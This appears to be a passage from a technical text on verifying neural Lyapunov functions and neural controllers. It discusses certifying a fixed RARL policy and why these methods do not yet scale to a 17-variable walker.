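Other recent work also verifies neural Lyapunov functions. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a logic solver to prove that a system returns to its target from a given set of states. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to certify a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. That system has three state variables. Such stability proofs bound the effect of a force only if the verified inequality includes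 the worst disturbance, as the inequality of Wei and colleagues does.

To certify a policy that RARL has already trained, one would keep the policy fixed and look for a V that fits it. This is harder than what Wei and colleagues did, because they could adjust the controller and V to each other and started both from a linear solution. They report that training from random weights often fails in larger systems. An existing policy may also have steep slopes, which loosen the bounds and increase the number of boxes.

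These methods are not yet close to handling the two-legged walker, which has 17 state variables. In the table, two more variables multiplied the time by about 38, and another two multiplied it by about 68. The systems differ in other ways too, but if every further pair of variables multiplied the time by 50, the walker would take about 48,000 years. Wei and colleagues call this growth a fundamental challenge and suggest splitting large systems into parts. Their method also assumes that the equations of motion are known and twice continuously differentiable, which excludes a rigid foot striking the ground.
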